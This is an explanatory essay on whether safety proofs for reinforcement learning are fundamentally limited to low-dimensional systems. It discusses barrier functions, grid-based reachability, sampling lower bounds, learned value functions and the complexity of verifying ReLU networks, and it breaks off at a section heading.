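# Is the restriction of provably safe reinforcement learning to low-dimensional systems fundamental or temporary?

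## What is proved, and what counts as dimension

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. Engineers used RL to build AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and now apply it to robots and self-driving cars.

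Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a problem when errors do damage. A penalty for collisions makes a learning driver collide less often but doesn't rule collisions out. Safe RL methods try to do better, and *RECREG* (2026), which presents one of them, divides them into two groups. Some include safety in the learning objective and hope that safe behaviour emerges. Others use a mechanism outside the agent to change or block its actions, and a large share of the methods labelled "provably safe" work this way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves that label for hard guarantees during both training and operation. A wider usage also includes controllers verified after training. In both usages, a proof shows that the controller never enters a forbidden state.

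Safety proofs in reinforcement learning exist mostly for systems that a few variables can describe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reached ten state variables with a quadrotor, and describes tasks of up to that size as ones where earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical. A walking robot has several times as many variables. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) names high-dimensional and partially observable settings as the dominant barrier to scaling in all the families of methods it covers. Much of the disagreement over whether that barrier is fundamental or temporary comes from people meaning different things by "proof", "dimension" and "fundamental", so the definitions come first.

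### Low average cost and proof

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tested methods for camera-based control on a car that must stop behind a stationary vehicle. The physical state consists of two numbers, the distance s to the obstacle and the car's speed v. In each 0.05-second step, the distance shrinks by 0.05 times the speed, and the speed shrinks by 0.05 times the deceleration. The controller then receives a new camera frame and sets the brake again. The car fails if the distance reaches zero before the speed does.

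Much of safe RL would handle this with a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formalism, in which the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost at or below a limit. If a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.01, then a policy that hits the obstacle on one approach in a hundred satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this notion of safety and states that it does not guarantee anything about each individual run, and that in practice one can only estimate the expectation from finitely many runs.

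Kushwaha and Biron describe two other constraints alongside the budget. A chance constraint requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ; *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both this and the budget as special cases of one general problem. Pointwise hard safety requires the constraint to hold at every time step, with no averaging. Yun and colleagues state this more precisely: the state must be in the safe set at every step, for every starting state in a given set. They add that algorithms that optimise under soft constraints sometimes start from the same formula, but the resulting policies are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

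Krasowski and colleagues model the checker as a function that returns 1 if it has verified an action as safe in a given state and 0 otherwise. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never returns 1 for an unsafe action, though it may return 0 for a safe one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every action is sound. The usefulness of a safety proof therefore depends on how much of the state space it covers, and a ten-dimensional result that certifies a sliver of the state space may be less useful than a four-dimensional one that certifies nearly all of it.

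Every proof is also about a model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that its possible behaviours include every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The model can be crude if it errs on the pessimistic side. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of mechanisms that block unsafe actions while the agent runs, describes a limit that matters for systems that use cameras. A shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

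### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Checking the hard demand directly would mean following every trajectory from every starting state, under every possible sequence of controls. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describes the standard alternative, which is to find a certificate. This is a function whose properties imply safety if they hold at each state, so they can be checked one state at a time without following trajectories.

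The idea rests on control-invariant sets. A set of states is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some admissible control can keep the system inside the set forever. For the car, the set of all states in which it has not yet hit anything is not control-invariant, because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second cannot stop in time. If the car can decelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is v²/16, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. The states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the obstacle form a control-invariant set. This is the largest collision-free control-invariant set, because from any other state the car hits the obstacle even under full braking.

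A control barrier function B describes such a set by its sign. The set consists of the states where B is at least zero, and all of them must be safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems in which the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control and U the set of controls that the actuators allow. In the form that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use, the condition on B is this:

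for every x with B(x) ≥ 0: max over u in U of [∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The term in square brackets is the rate at which B changes when the controller applies u. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set, where B is zero, the best available control must therefore be able to stop B from falling, a condition that goes back to Nagumo's work on invariant sets in the 1940s. Inside the set, B may fall, but the limit on how fast shrinks to zero near the edge.

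For the car, the whole proof takes a few lines. Let B(s, v) = s − v²/(2A), where A is the maximum deceleration. While the car moves, the distance s falls at rate v and the speed falls at rate a, the current deceleration, so B changes at the rate −v + va/A. Under full braking, a = A and this rate is zero. The condition then reduces to α(B) ≥ 0, which holds wherever B ≥ 0. This proves the condition for every state in the set at once, without a computer. The more obvious candidate, the distance s, fails. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on a, and at s = 0 any positive speed violates the condition for every α.

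Ames and colleagues also give a recipe for finding the right B. One chooses an emergency manoeuvre and a measure of safety, and B is the worst value the measure takes along the manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the measure is distance, this gives the B above, the distance left when the car stops. They warn that where no closed formula exists, and one has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate gradients numerically, the approach gets hard as the dimension of the system grows.

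Two theorems justify this approach. Under mild regularity conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks a control satisfying the inequality keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if a bounded, closed set has a smooth description and some controller can keep the system inside it, the function that describes the set is a control barrier function there. So, at least for sets with smooth edges, we lose nothing by looking for barrier functions instead of reasoning about trajectories. The difficulty with high-dimensional systems must therefore come from finding and checking the function.

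### The words "for every state"

The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every state. Vertovec and colleagues write the task as a logical formula requiring that, for every state in the safe set, either B is negative or the inequality holds, and that B is negative for every state outside the safe set. A verifier is a program that takes such a formula and proves it for all inputs in a region, refutes it, or stops without an answer. A single bad state refutes the formula, but a proof must cover infinitely many states. Even a million successful tests are not a proof, because an untested state might violate the formula.

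The proof for the car used algebra. This doesn't work when B is a neural network trained to resemble a barrier function, because the network has no simple formula in which terms cancel. Vertovec and colleagues therefore call such a network a candidate, and it proves nothing until a verifier has passed it. The section "Learned certificates and guarantees computed while the system runs" covers how researchers train candidates. In the theory of computation, a certificate is evidence that can be checked quickly, but Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that their use of the word doesn't imply this.

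### Guarantees from samples

Another family of results, also called guarantees, scales far better. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on learned certificates for systems with random disturbances, gives a typical example. The method draws N states at random from a chosen distribution and requires the certificate's condition to hold at each of them. If N is at least 2(log(1/δ) + d_v)/ε, then with confidence 1 − δ the condition fails on at most a fraction ε of the states, weighted by that distribution. In results of this type, d_v is the number of quantities that the final optimisation can adjust. With d_v = 100, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 22,800 samples. The dimension of the state does not appear in the formula.

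The condition may fail in the remaining one per cent of the states, and nobody knows where that region lies. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the car's distance runs from 0 to 60 metres and its speed from 0 to 30 metres per second. One per cent of that rectangle is as large as the strip of all states within 60 centimetres of the obstacle. With more dimensions, the same percentage can span more of each variable's range. In a box with ten variables, a smaller box that spans 63 per cent of the range of every variable takes up only one per cent of the volume. Cai and colleagues state that their bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely holds if the condition is also satisfied in the leftover region, which the samples cannot establish.

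*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) samples whole trajectories and obtains a statement of the same type. With a certain confidence, the certificate will remain valid for a new trajectory from the same distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee does not cover trajectories from outside that distribution, such as those of a car on an unusual road.

A deductive proof can have a probability in its conclusion. The overview article on shields describes a drone that flies between buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5 per cent per step. From that model one can calculate, for every state, the exact probability of a crash within the next 20 steps, and block any action that raises it above a threshold. This result is deduced from the model for all states, whereas a statistical guarantee infers from sampled states to unsampled ones. The question whether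 safety proofs must stay confined to low dimensions concerns the deductive type, since in statistical results such as the one above, the number of samples needed already doesn't depend on the state dimension.

### Four sizes

Papers on provably safe reinforcement learning use "size" to mean four different numbers, so a claim that a method "scales" may refer to any of them.

| Size | What it counts | Braking car |
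|---|---|---|
| State dimension (n) | Variables that fix the physical situation | 2 |
| Observation dimension (d) | Values the controller receives | 1,024 pixel values for a grey frame, 3,072 in colour, plus the speed |
| Network parameters | Adjustable numbers in the controller or certificate | About 220,000 in the grey-frame controller |
| Time horizon | Steps that the proof covers | 200 for ten seconds; unlimited with an invariant set |

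State dimension is the number of variables that specify a state in the claim "for every state", and it is partly the modeller's choice. If the vehicle ahead may move, its speed becomes a third variable, and if the road may be wet, the grip of the tyres becomes a fourth. The running example in Wang and colleagues' tutorial, a car on a race track, needs five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Modellers can also remove variables. The article on shields recommends dropping those with no bearing on safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, which can shrink the model a great deal. Wang and colleagues' guide to choosing a method bases the choice on two properties, the state dimension and whether the equations of motion are available in closed form.

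The observation dimension d depends on the sensor. Cai and colleagues used frames of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 1,024 values in grey and 3,072 in colour, while a full high-definition colour frame has about six million. A better camera would therefore multiply d by thousands, but n would stay at 2, because the car's distance and speed still determine everything that matters for a collision. Images also create a difficulty that comes before any question of computing time. Cai and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to describe mathematically which images are possible from a given state, so there is no precise statement to verify. They replace the camera with a network that generates a frame from the distance and four other numbers that represent the surroundings. The statement to verify then covers every distance and every value of those four numbers, instead of every image. Their results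 are in the section "Verifying controllers that see images".

The number of parameters measures the size of the network and does not closely follow either of the other two. The layers that Cai and colleagues list for their grey-frame controller contain about 220,000 parameters. About 122,000 of these are in the last few layers, whose only two inputs are the network's own estimate of the distance and the measured speed. One could double the number of parameters without changing the car or the camera. Vertovec and colleagues list the size of the network and the dimension of the system as separate constraints on verification, and their own contribution addresses the network. A result on verifying larger networks may therefore not apply to systems with more state variables.

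The time horizon is the number of steps for which the guarantee holds. Cai and colleagues define safety up to a bounded step, and at 20 frames a second, ten seconds of driving is 200 steps. One way to reason about several steps together is to chain copies of the controller, the image generator and the car's motion into a single large network. Each extra step adds another copy of all three and four new numbers for the surroundings, so a longer horizon adds dimensions. An invariant set avoids this growth, because if the barrier condition holds at every state in the set, the guarantee holds forever. But the condition must then be proved for every state in the set, which is why state dimension matters so much in the rest of the subject.

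### "Fundamental" and "temporary"

People who call the restriction to low dimensions fundamental may have any of three claims in mind.

The kind of limit with the mildest practical consequences is a worst-case limit, which means that no method can work for all systems. Such a theorem covers every system that fits a definition, including those built to be as difficult as possible, so it could hold even if every machine anyone will ever manufacture had an easy proof. The braking car, for example, belongs to a large class of nonlinear systems, many of them hard, but its own proof took a few lines of algebra.

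A method limit means that no method of a given class can do a particular task. Cai and colleagues divided the car's state space into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and a third variable divided equally finely would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to a million. On a uniform grid, each further variable divided this way multiplies the number of cells by 100, however powerful the computer. This limit is permanent, but it applies only to methods that use a uniform grid.

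A practical limit would mean that no method can make reinforcement learning provably safe for the systems people care about, such as vehicles, aircraft and robots that see through cameras. This claim would matter most to an engineer, and it is the hardest to establish. Establishing it would require a property that these systems share and that rules out every possible method, including methods that exploit the systems' regularities. A practical limit would imply a worst-case limit, but neither a worst-case limit nor a method limit implies a practical one, though both inferences are common in discussion.

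"Temporary" also has more than one meaning. A limit may give way to faster computation, when better hardware or a better verifier proves the same statement sooner. This kind of progress is easy to recognise, because the running time falls for a fixed system and property, or n rises for a fixed running time.

Changing what is proved may also remove a limit. In the car example, the computer could check before each new command that full braking would still stop the car in time afterwards, so nobody would have to prove in advance that the brakes suffice from every state in a set. Each check requires computing one trajectory instead of analysing a whole region. The car stays safe for ever if it starts in a state that passes the check and brakes fully whenever a command would fail it. Yun and colleagues do something similar for their ten-variable quadrotor. A learned backup policy steers it towards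 a small region already proved safe, and only that region needs a certificate in advance. They write that the framework they build on "shifts rather than eliminates the difficulty", because somebody still has to supply a good backup policy, and a poor one protects only a small set of states.

Other changes to the theorem's statement can weaken the guarantee. A proof for 20 steps does not cover the twenty-first, and a proof about generated images covers only images the generator can produce. Faster computation does not change what "safe" means, but whenever the statement changes, we have to check whether the new theorem still covers what people wanted from the old one.

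## The curse of dimensionality

The usual explanation for why safety proofs only cover systems with a few variables is the curse of dimensionality, which means that the computation needed to cover every state grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s while developing dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem by working backward from its end. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute the largest safe set, is a form of dynamic programming and has the same problem.

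### Reachability on a grid

The method starts from a margin function ℓ(x), which is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in states where the system has already failed. For the braking car, ℓ can be the distance s to the obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin the system reaches between time t and the horizon T if the control is as good as possible and any disturbance, such as wind, is as harmful as possible. If V is positive at the start, some controller keeps the system safe until T. The states with V ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. For the car, with no disturbance and enough time to stop, V is the barrier function from the previous section, s − v²/16.

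Most systems have no such formula, so a solver computes V numerically from the equation that it satisfies:

min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance d. The solver lays a grid over the state space and sets V to ℓ at every grid point, because only the current margin matters at the final time. It then works backward in short time steps. At each grid point, it estimates the slope of V along every axis from the neighbouring points, finds the control that raises V fastest and the disturbance that lowers it fastest, and updates V accordingly. If the new value is higher than the old one, it keeps the old one, since a longer horizon can't make a state safer. Once the steps have covered the horizon, the sign of V classifies each point as safe or unsafe.

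With 100 points per axis, the grid has 100ⁿ points. The memory figures assume four bytes per point and a single copy of V.

| State dimension (n) | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 400 million terabytes |

Software is much better than it was a decade ago. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable problem with 51 points per axis, about 6.8 million cells, in 0.22 seconds. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so at the same speed per cell, 100 points per axis would take six or seven seconds. Six variables would then take about 18 hours and ten variables about 200,000 years, even with enough memory. At that resolution, a computer 100 times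 faster could handle one more variable in the same time. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential scaling is unchanged and that "we only move the constants".

Published uses of the grid method stop at about the number of dimensions where the table's memory requirements become difficult to meet. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) found that engineers had deployed the method on systems with at most six dimensions. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) gives the same limit.

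Even when the grid fits in memory, the computed V is an approximation that approaches the true V as the cells shrink. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on problems with four variables, and the two versions classified up to 0.1 per cent of the cells differently. They recommend treating a thin band along the boundary of the unsafe set as uncertain. A strict proof must also cover the states between grid points, which requires a bound on how fast V can change between them.

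### What any sampling method has to pay

A grid is only one way to choose states. A better method might place few points where a function changes slowly and many where it changes quickly, or choose each new point based on earlier results. A short argument shows that all such methods are limited if they learn about the function only by evaluating it at chosen points.

If every state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the states fill an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Suppose we want to certify that a function h, such as the left-hand side of the barrier condition, is non-negative on the whole cube. Assume h has a known Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L times r between two states that differ by at most r in every variable. If every evaluation returns the same safety margin m, an evaluation at x guarantees h ≥ 0 at every state within m/L of x in every variable. These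 states form a small cube with side 2m/L and volume (2m/L)ⁿ. Covering a volume of 1 with such cubes takes at least (L/(2m))ⁿ evaluations.

The small cubes must cover every state for the method to be sound. Suppose that some state z lies outside all of them. Consider a second function that equals m everywhere except in a dent around z, where it falls with slope L to just below zero. This function has the same Lipschitz constant and the same value at every point evaluated so far, so a method that declares the first function non-negative would wrongly declare the second non-negative too. Choosing the points adaptively doesn't help, because every evaluation returns m and so gives no information about where to evaluate next.

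If L/2m = 5, each evaluation covers a tenth of a variable's range on either side, which is generous. The method then needs 25 evaluations for n = 2, 15,625 for n = 6 and about 244 million for n = 12. A regular grid with five points per axis uses exactly this many, so neither the bound nor the grid can be improved. Halving the margin m multiplies the count for n = 12 by 4,096.

Random testing doesn't solve the problem either. With twelve variables, a dent can occupy one part in 244 million of the cube. A million evaluations at random points would hit a randomly placed dent with a probability of at most 0.4 per cent, so passing every test would be almost no evidence that the dent is absent. This argument also favours the method by assuming that L is known. Without a bound on L, a dent can be arbitrarily narrow, and no finite number of evaluations can certify anything.

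### Four premises and what happens without them

The argument applies to methods that have only black-box access, must handle the worst function in the class, must give a guarantee at every point, and must cover the full state space. A method that proves safety in high dimensions has to relax at least one of these conditions.

The assumption of black-box access is the easiest to challenge, because the designer of a controller usually has its program and often the equations of motion. The proof for the braking car, for example, needed no evaluations. A verifier that reads the weights of a neural network can bound the output over an entire box of inputs at once, so the bound accounts for any dent inside the box. For linear dynamics, the Hopf formula yields V at a single state without a grid. Weekly and Bayen describe extensions to nonlinear systems that bound the error of a linear approximation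 and treat that error as an additional opponent. The resulting guarantees are conservative but extend to high state dimensions. The sampling bound doesn't apply to these methods because they use more than samples. They aren't necessarily fast, though, and the section "What complexity theory says about verification" explains how hard the problem remains when the network's weights are known.

There is no particular reason to expect a physical system to produce the worst-case function, which is flat except for a narrow dent. For regular enough functions, a few samples suffice. For example, k values completely determine a polynomial of degree below k in one variable. But someone has to show that the function is regular, and it is reasonable to suspect that trained neural networks have dents. Adversarial examples are dents of this sort, where an imperceptible change to a correctly classified input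 makes the network misclassify it.

In practice, margins also vary. Far from the boundary of the safe set, h may be large enough for one evaluation to verify a large cube, so dense sampling may be needed only near the boundary. This saves many evaluations in low dimensions, but the boundary of an n-dimensional set has n − 1 dimensions, so the exponent falls only from n to about n − 1.

The exponential dependence on dimension disappears if the guarantee no longer has to hold at every point, as with the statistical guarantees in the previous section. The failures these guarantees allow are a particular risk for controllers that maximise reward. The fastest route often runs close to the boundary of the safe set, so a policy may visit that region far more often than uniform sampling would.

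A proof may need to cover much less than the full state space. A system might be able to check only the states it actually visits (see "Learned certificates and guarantees computed while the system runs"), and camera images may depend on a few underlying variables (see "Verifying controllers that see images"). Jang and Xiao's work shows how much such a reduction can achieve and where it may stop. They train one network to give the value function for a robot among any number of round obstacles. Capping the margin at a constant δ leaves the safe set unchanged, and an obstacle provably has no effect on the capped value if it is further away than δ plus the distance the robot can travel within the horizon. The network therefore needs only the obstacles inside a window around the robot. It accepts at most six, and a preprocessing step merges any surplus into larger discs, which can only make the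 result more cautious.

Each disc has two coordinates and a radius, so six discs and the remaining time make 19 numbers, however large the scene. With L/2m = 5, covering these 19 dimensions would still take about 19 trillion evaluations. Jang and Xiao instead search the space for violations and train on the worst ones they find. They use the theorem about certificates as a training target and do not claim that the finished network satisfies it.

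### The theorems

The dent argument concerns checking one given function. Computing a value function is a larger task, and *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) proves a bound for it. The state has n variables and the control has k, all between 0 and 1. A problem consists of a cost for each state and control and a probability density for the next state, both with a bounded Lipschitz constant. An algorithm may request the cost and the density at any combination of state, control and next state, using earlier answers to choose later requests, and may do exact arithmetic. It must output the lowest achievable expected cost, with later costs discounted, to within ε in every state.

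Chow and Tsitsiklis's proof begins with a problem in which every next state is equally likely. A combination of state, control and next state has 2n + k coordinates, and the proof divides the space of these combinations into small cells. If an algorithm makes fewer requests than a quarter of the number of cells, it leaves many cells unsampled. In those cells, the proof makes small pyramid-shaped changes to the density, raising it where the next state has a low cost and lowering it by the same amount where the cost is high. The algorithm receives the same answers for both problems and gives the same output, but their optimal costs differ by more than 2ε, so the output must be off by more than ε for at least one of them.

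For a fixed discount factor, the number of requests therefore grows as (1/ε)^(2n + k). Known grid methods attain this rate, so no other sampling method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of requests by 32 with two state variables and one control, and by 16,384 with six state variables and two controls.

The theorem concerns expected cost in systems with smooth random transitions, so it doesn't cover the braking car, which moves deterministically. It also bounds the work of computing the value function, which may not be the work of finding a good policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally remarked that the same bounds carry over to near-optimal policies, but in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007) they conceded that their short argument was not sufficient, although they still considered the claim most likely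 true. This gap matters for reinforcement learning because the theorem doesn't rule out an agent learning to drive safely in many dimensions, and agents often do learn such things, even though computing the value of every state still takes a lot of computation.

Random sampling can sometimes defeat a bound of this type, because the pyramids can't be placed to avoid points that haven't been drawn yet. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that randomised algorithms break the curse for discrete decision processes, in which the agent chooses among finitely many actions. The method draws a moderate number of states at random and computes their values from one another. It replaces the integral over all next states with an average over the sample, because random samples estimate averages well in any dimension.

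*A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) showed that the result is narrower than it first appeared. It applies only to problems in which all but a vanishingly small fraction of the state variables behave almost exactly like independent, uniformly distributed random numbers. The state of a machine doesn't behave like that. A car's distance and speed, for example, barely change in a twentieth of a second.

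Neural networks might seem to offer another escape, since many functions in control are simple enough for a small network to represent. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, asked how many samples any training algorithm needs to recover an unknown network. ReLU networks, the most common kind, consist of layers of weighted sums in which negative results become zero. The algorithm has the architecture and a bound c on the size of the coefficients, and it may choose its sample points adaptively and at random. It has to match the unknown network to within ε at every input, which mathematicians call uniform accuracy. For ε = 1/1024, n inputs and L layers of width up to 3n (L now counts layers), the number of samples must be at least

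2ⁿ · c^(nL) · (3n)^(n(L−2)).

With three layers and c = 2, this is about 9,000 samples for two inputs and about 570 trillion for six. With seven layers and 15 inputs, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The general bound has the same form as the covering count, but it replaces the Lipschitz constant with a quantity that grows exponentially with depth, because deep networks with moderate coefficients can still produce very steep spikes. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that is exponential in the input dimension.

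By contrast, if a small average error is enough, the number of samples grows only polynomially with n. The largest error can be far above the average even with one input. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function, and its largest error was 0.19, about 70 times its average error of 0.0028.

The theorem has two limits that matter for safety proofs. First, as Berner and colleagues point out, an algorithm that knows more about the target function may do much better. Second, their bound is about recovering an unknown network from samples, whereas a verifier checking a trained certificate has all of the certificate's weights.

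### Why learned value functions don't refute the argument

Since 2021, researchers have been computing reachability value functions for systems with far more than six variables. Bansal and Tomlin started this line of work with DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network. The method represents V as ℓ(x) + (T − t) · O(x, t), where O is the network's output, so V always has the correct value, ℓ(x), at the end of the horizon. Training draws random states and times and adjusts the weights to shrink the residual, the amount by which the left-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation differs from zero. This procedure does not require storage that grows exponentially with n.

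That doesn't contradict any of the theorems, which leave open whether a network can closely approximate the true V. For many systems it evidently can. The covering argument is about using samples to establish that the learned function has no local errors anywhere. The residual can be nearly zero at ten million random states even if the function is wrong somewhere between them.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) report in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* that training on the residual can also lead DeepReach to non-physical solutions, far from the true V, while the training loss looks low. To address this, they simulate many control sequences from each sampled state, keep the best one, and use its worst margin as an approximate label for V. With these labels they trained value functions for systems with up to 40 state variables. The final assurance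 is probabilistic because it comes from a statistical test on samples.

Jang and Xiao prove that a function with bounded slopes, the right value at the end of the horizon, and zero residual at almost every state is nowhere below the true V. If it errs, it errs by calling unsafe states safe, and more training can't remove this concern. Feng, Qiu and Bansal, however, cite a theoretical result that DeepReach recovers the exact solution as its loss goes to zero. These results are compatible if the loss measures the largest residual of a smooth network. Such a network can approximate a wrong solution with a kink by rounding off the kink within a thin layer, where the residual is large. This layer barely affects the average residual over random states but raises the maximum, so the distinction between average and uniform accuracy also matters in training.

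*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can conceal. Its test system has 40 variables, one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers" that the publisher influences, and a nearly closed-form solution exists for comparison. The label-guided successor of DeepReach scored 0.983 out of 1 for overlap between the predicted safe set and the set that its controller kept safe, and only 0.25 per cent of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. Lee and colleagues then cut 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space and drew the predicted boundary in each. The boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 slices and was missing in 9. The slices make up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional volume, so these failures hardly change the overall score. The paper's own method had the wrong number of curves in 27 slices, but it also wrongly classified more states as safe,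 at 3 per cent.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., 2026) reports the largest tests so far, on problems with up to 80 state variables and on inputs with more than 16,000 values. Its solver avoids the slopes of V, which neural networks represent poorly in high dimensions. Instead, for each control input, it simulates one step with the input at its maximum and one with the input at its minimum, then compares V at the two resulting states. A second network learns to imitate the better choices. Training proceeds backward through time in windows. Once a window is finished, its networks are frozen and provide the end values for the window that precedes it in time.

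The 80-variable problem is the publisher-subscriber system again, with 79 subscribers. Because it splits into small independent parts, Feng, Sahin and colleagues can compare their result with the exact solution. Their network had a mean squared error of 0.023 and labelled as safe about 2.1 per cent of the states from which the system fails. The label-guided DeepReach did about equally well, with 0.026 and 2.1 per cent. Both networks approximate the 80-dimensional function well, but neither is a certificate, because a sound method by definition labels no failing state as safe.

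For two smaller problems, Feng, Sahin and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. They report a "verified volume", the part of the state space where a test on samples supports a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, at a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. In one problem, two cars with ten state variables between them must pass each other at a bottleneck. The test verified 100 per cent of the region from which the cars would normally start. Of 100,000 simulated runs from that region, 286 failed. That rate of 0.29 per cent is within the permitted 1 per cent, but "verified" in the sense of the previous section would mean no failures. In the other problem, a quadrotor with 13 state variables flies through a gate. The test verified 3.65 per cent of the state space, and most of the rest is unsafe under any controller because gravity soon pushes the quadrotor past its speed limit. They report no verified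 volume for the 80-variable system.

The 16,000 values in the observation are the pixels of a 128 by 128 black-and-white map of the race track around a small car, seen from above. The network combines this map with the car's speed, turning rate, slip angle and steering angle. The state dimension is still small, because the car's motion has only seven variables in the 2025 work of Feng, Qiu and Bansal. On the physical car, a laptop drew the image from a map of the track and a motion-capture system that located the car.

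With the learned safety filter, the simulated car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, on familiar and unfamiliar tracks. Without it, the same controller collided in about half the trials. The physical car completed ten laps on a new track without touching a wall. This is strong evidence that the filter works, and much easier to get than a proof, which nobody has for this system. But the sample is small. If the filter failed in 6 per cent of such trials, it would still get through 50 trials without a collision about one time in twenty.

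Feng, Sahin and colleagues say that their solver's method of drawing training states from the entire state space scales poorly to high-dimensional tasks with many physical contacts, such as a hand manipulating an object. They suggest collecting data along simulated runs instead. That would make the network more accurate on the states the system tends to visit, but other states would be examined less.

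## What complexity theory says about verification

The sampling bound doesn't apply to a verifier that knows every weight of the network. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a program that checks each one can decide exactly whether a property holds for every input. Complexity theory studies how the running time of such programs grows with the size of the problem.

### Easy to refute, hard to prove

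Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A proposed choice is quick to check, though finding one that works may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

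Verifying a network is a problem in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. If the claim is that a network's output stays below a limit for every input in a box, a single input that breaks the limit refutes it. Anyone can check that input by running the network once. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence that works for every "yes" answer.

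In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a specification is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network is safe for every input is therefore co-NP-complete. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), the 2017 result covers networks with a single hidden layer if they have more outputs than inputs. The 2024 paper proves that verification is co-NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

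*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how to encode a logical formula in such a small network. The formula has m clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let t be x for a plain literal and 1 − x for a negated one. For each literal in a clause, one unit computes max(0, t − 1/2) and enters the output with weight 2/3, so a true literal adds 1/3 and a false one adds nothing. A fourth unit subtracts any amount by which the average of the clause's three t values exceeds 1/3, so that a clause with two or three true literals counts no more than a clause with one.

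Each clause now contributes 1/3 if at least one of its literals is true, and 0 otherwise. Soltanalian proves that rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the largest output is m/3 if the formula has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 if it has none. Proving that the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3 therefore proves that none of the 2ⁿ ways to set n variables solves the formula.

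### How dimension enters the exponent

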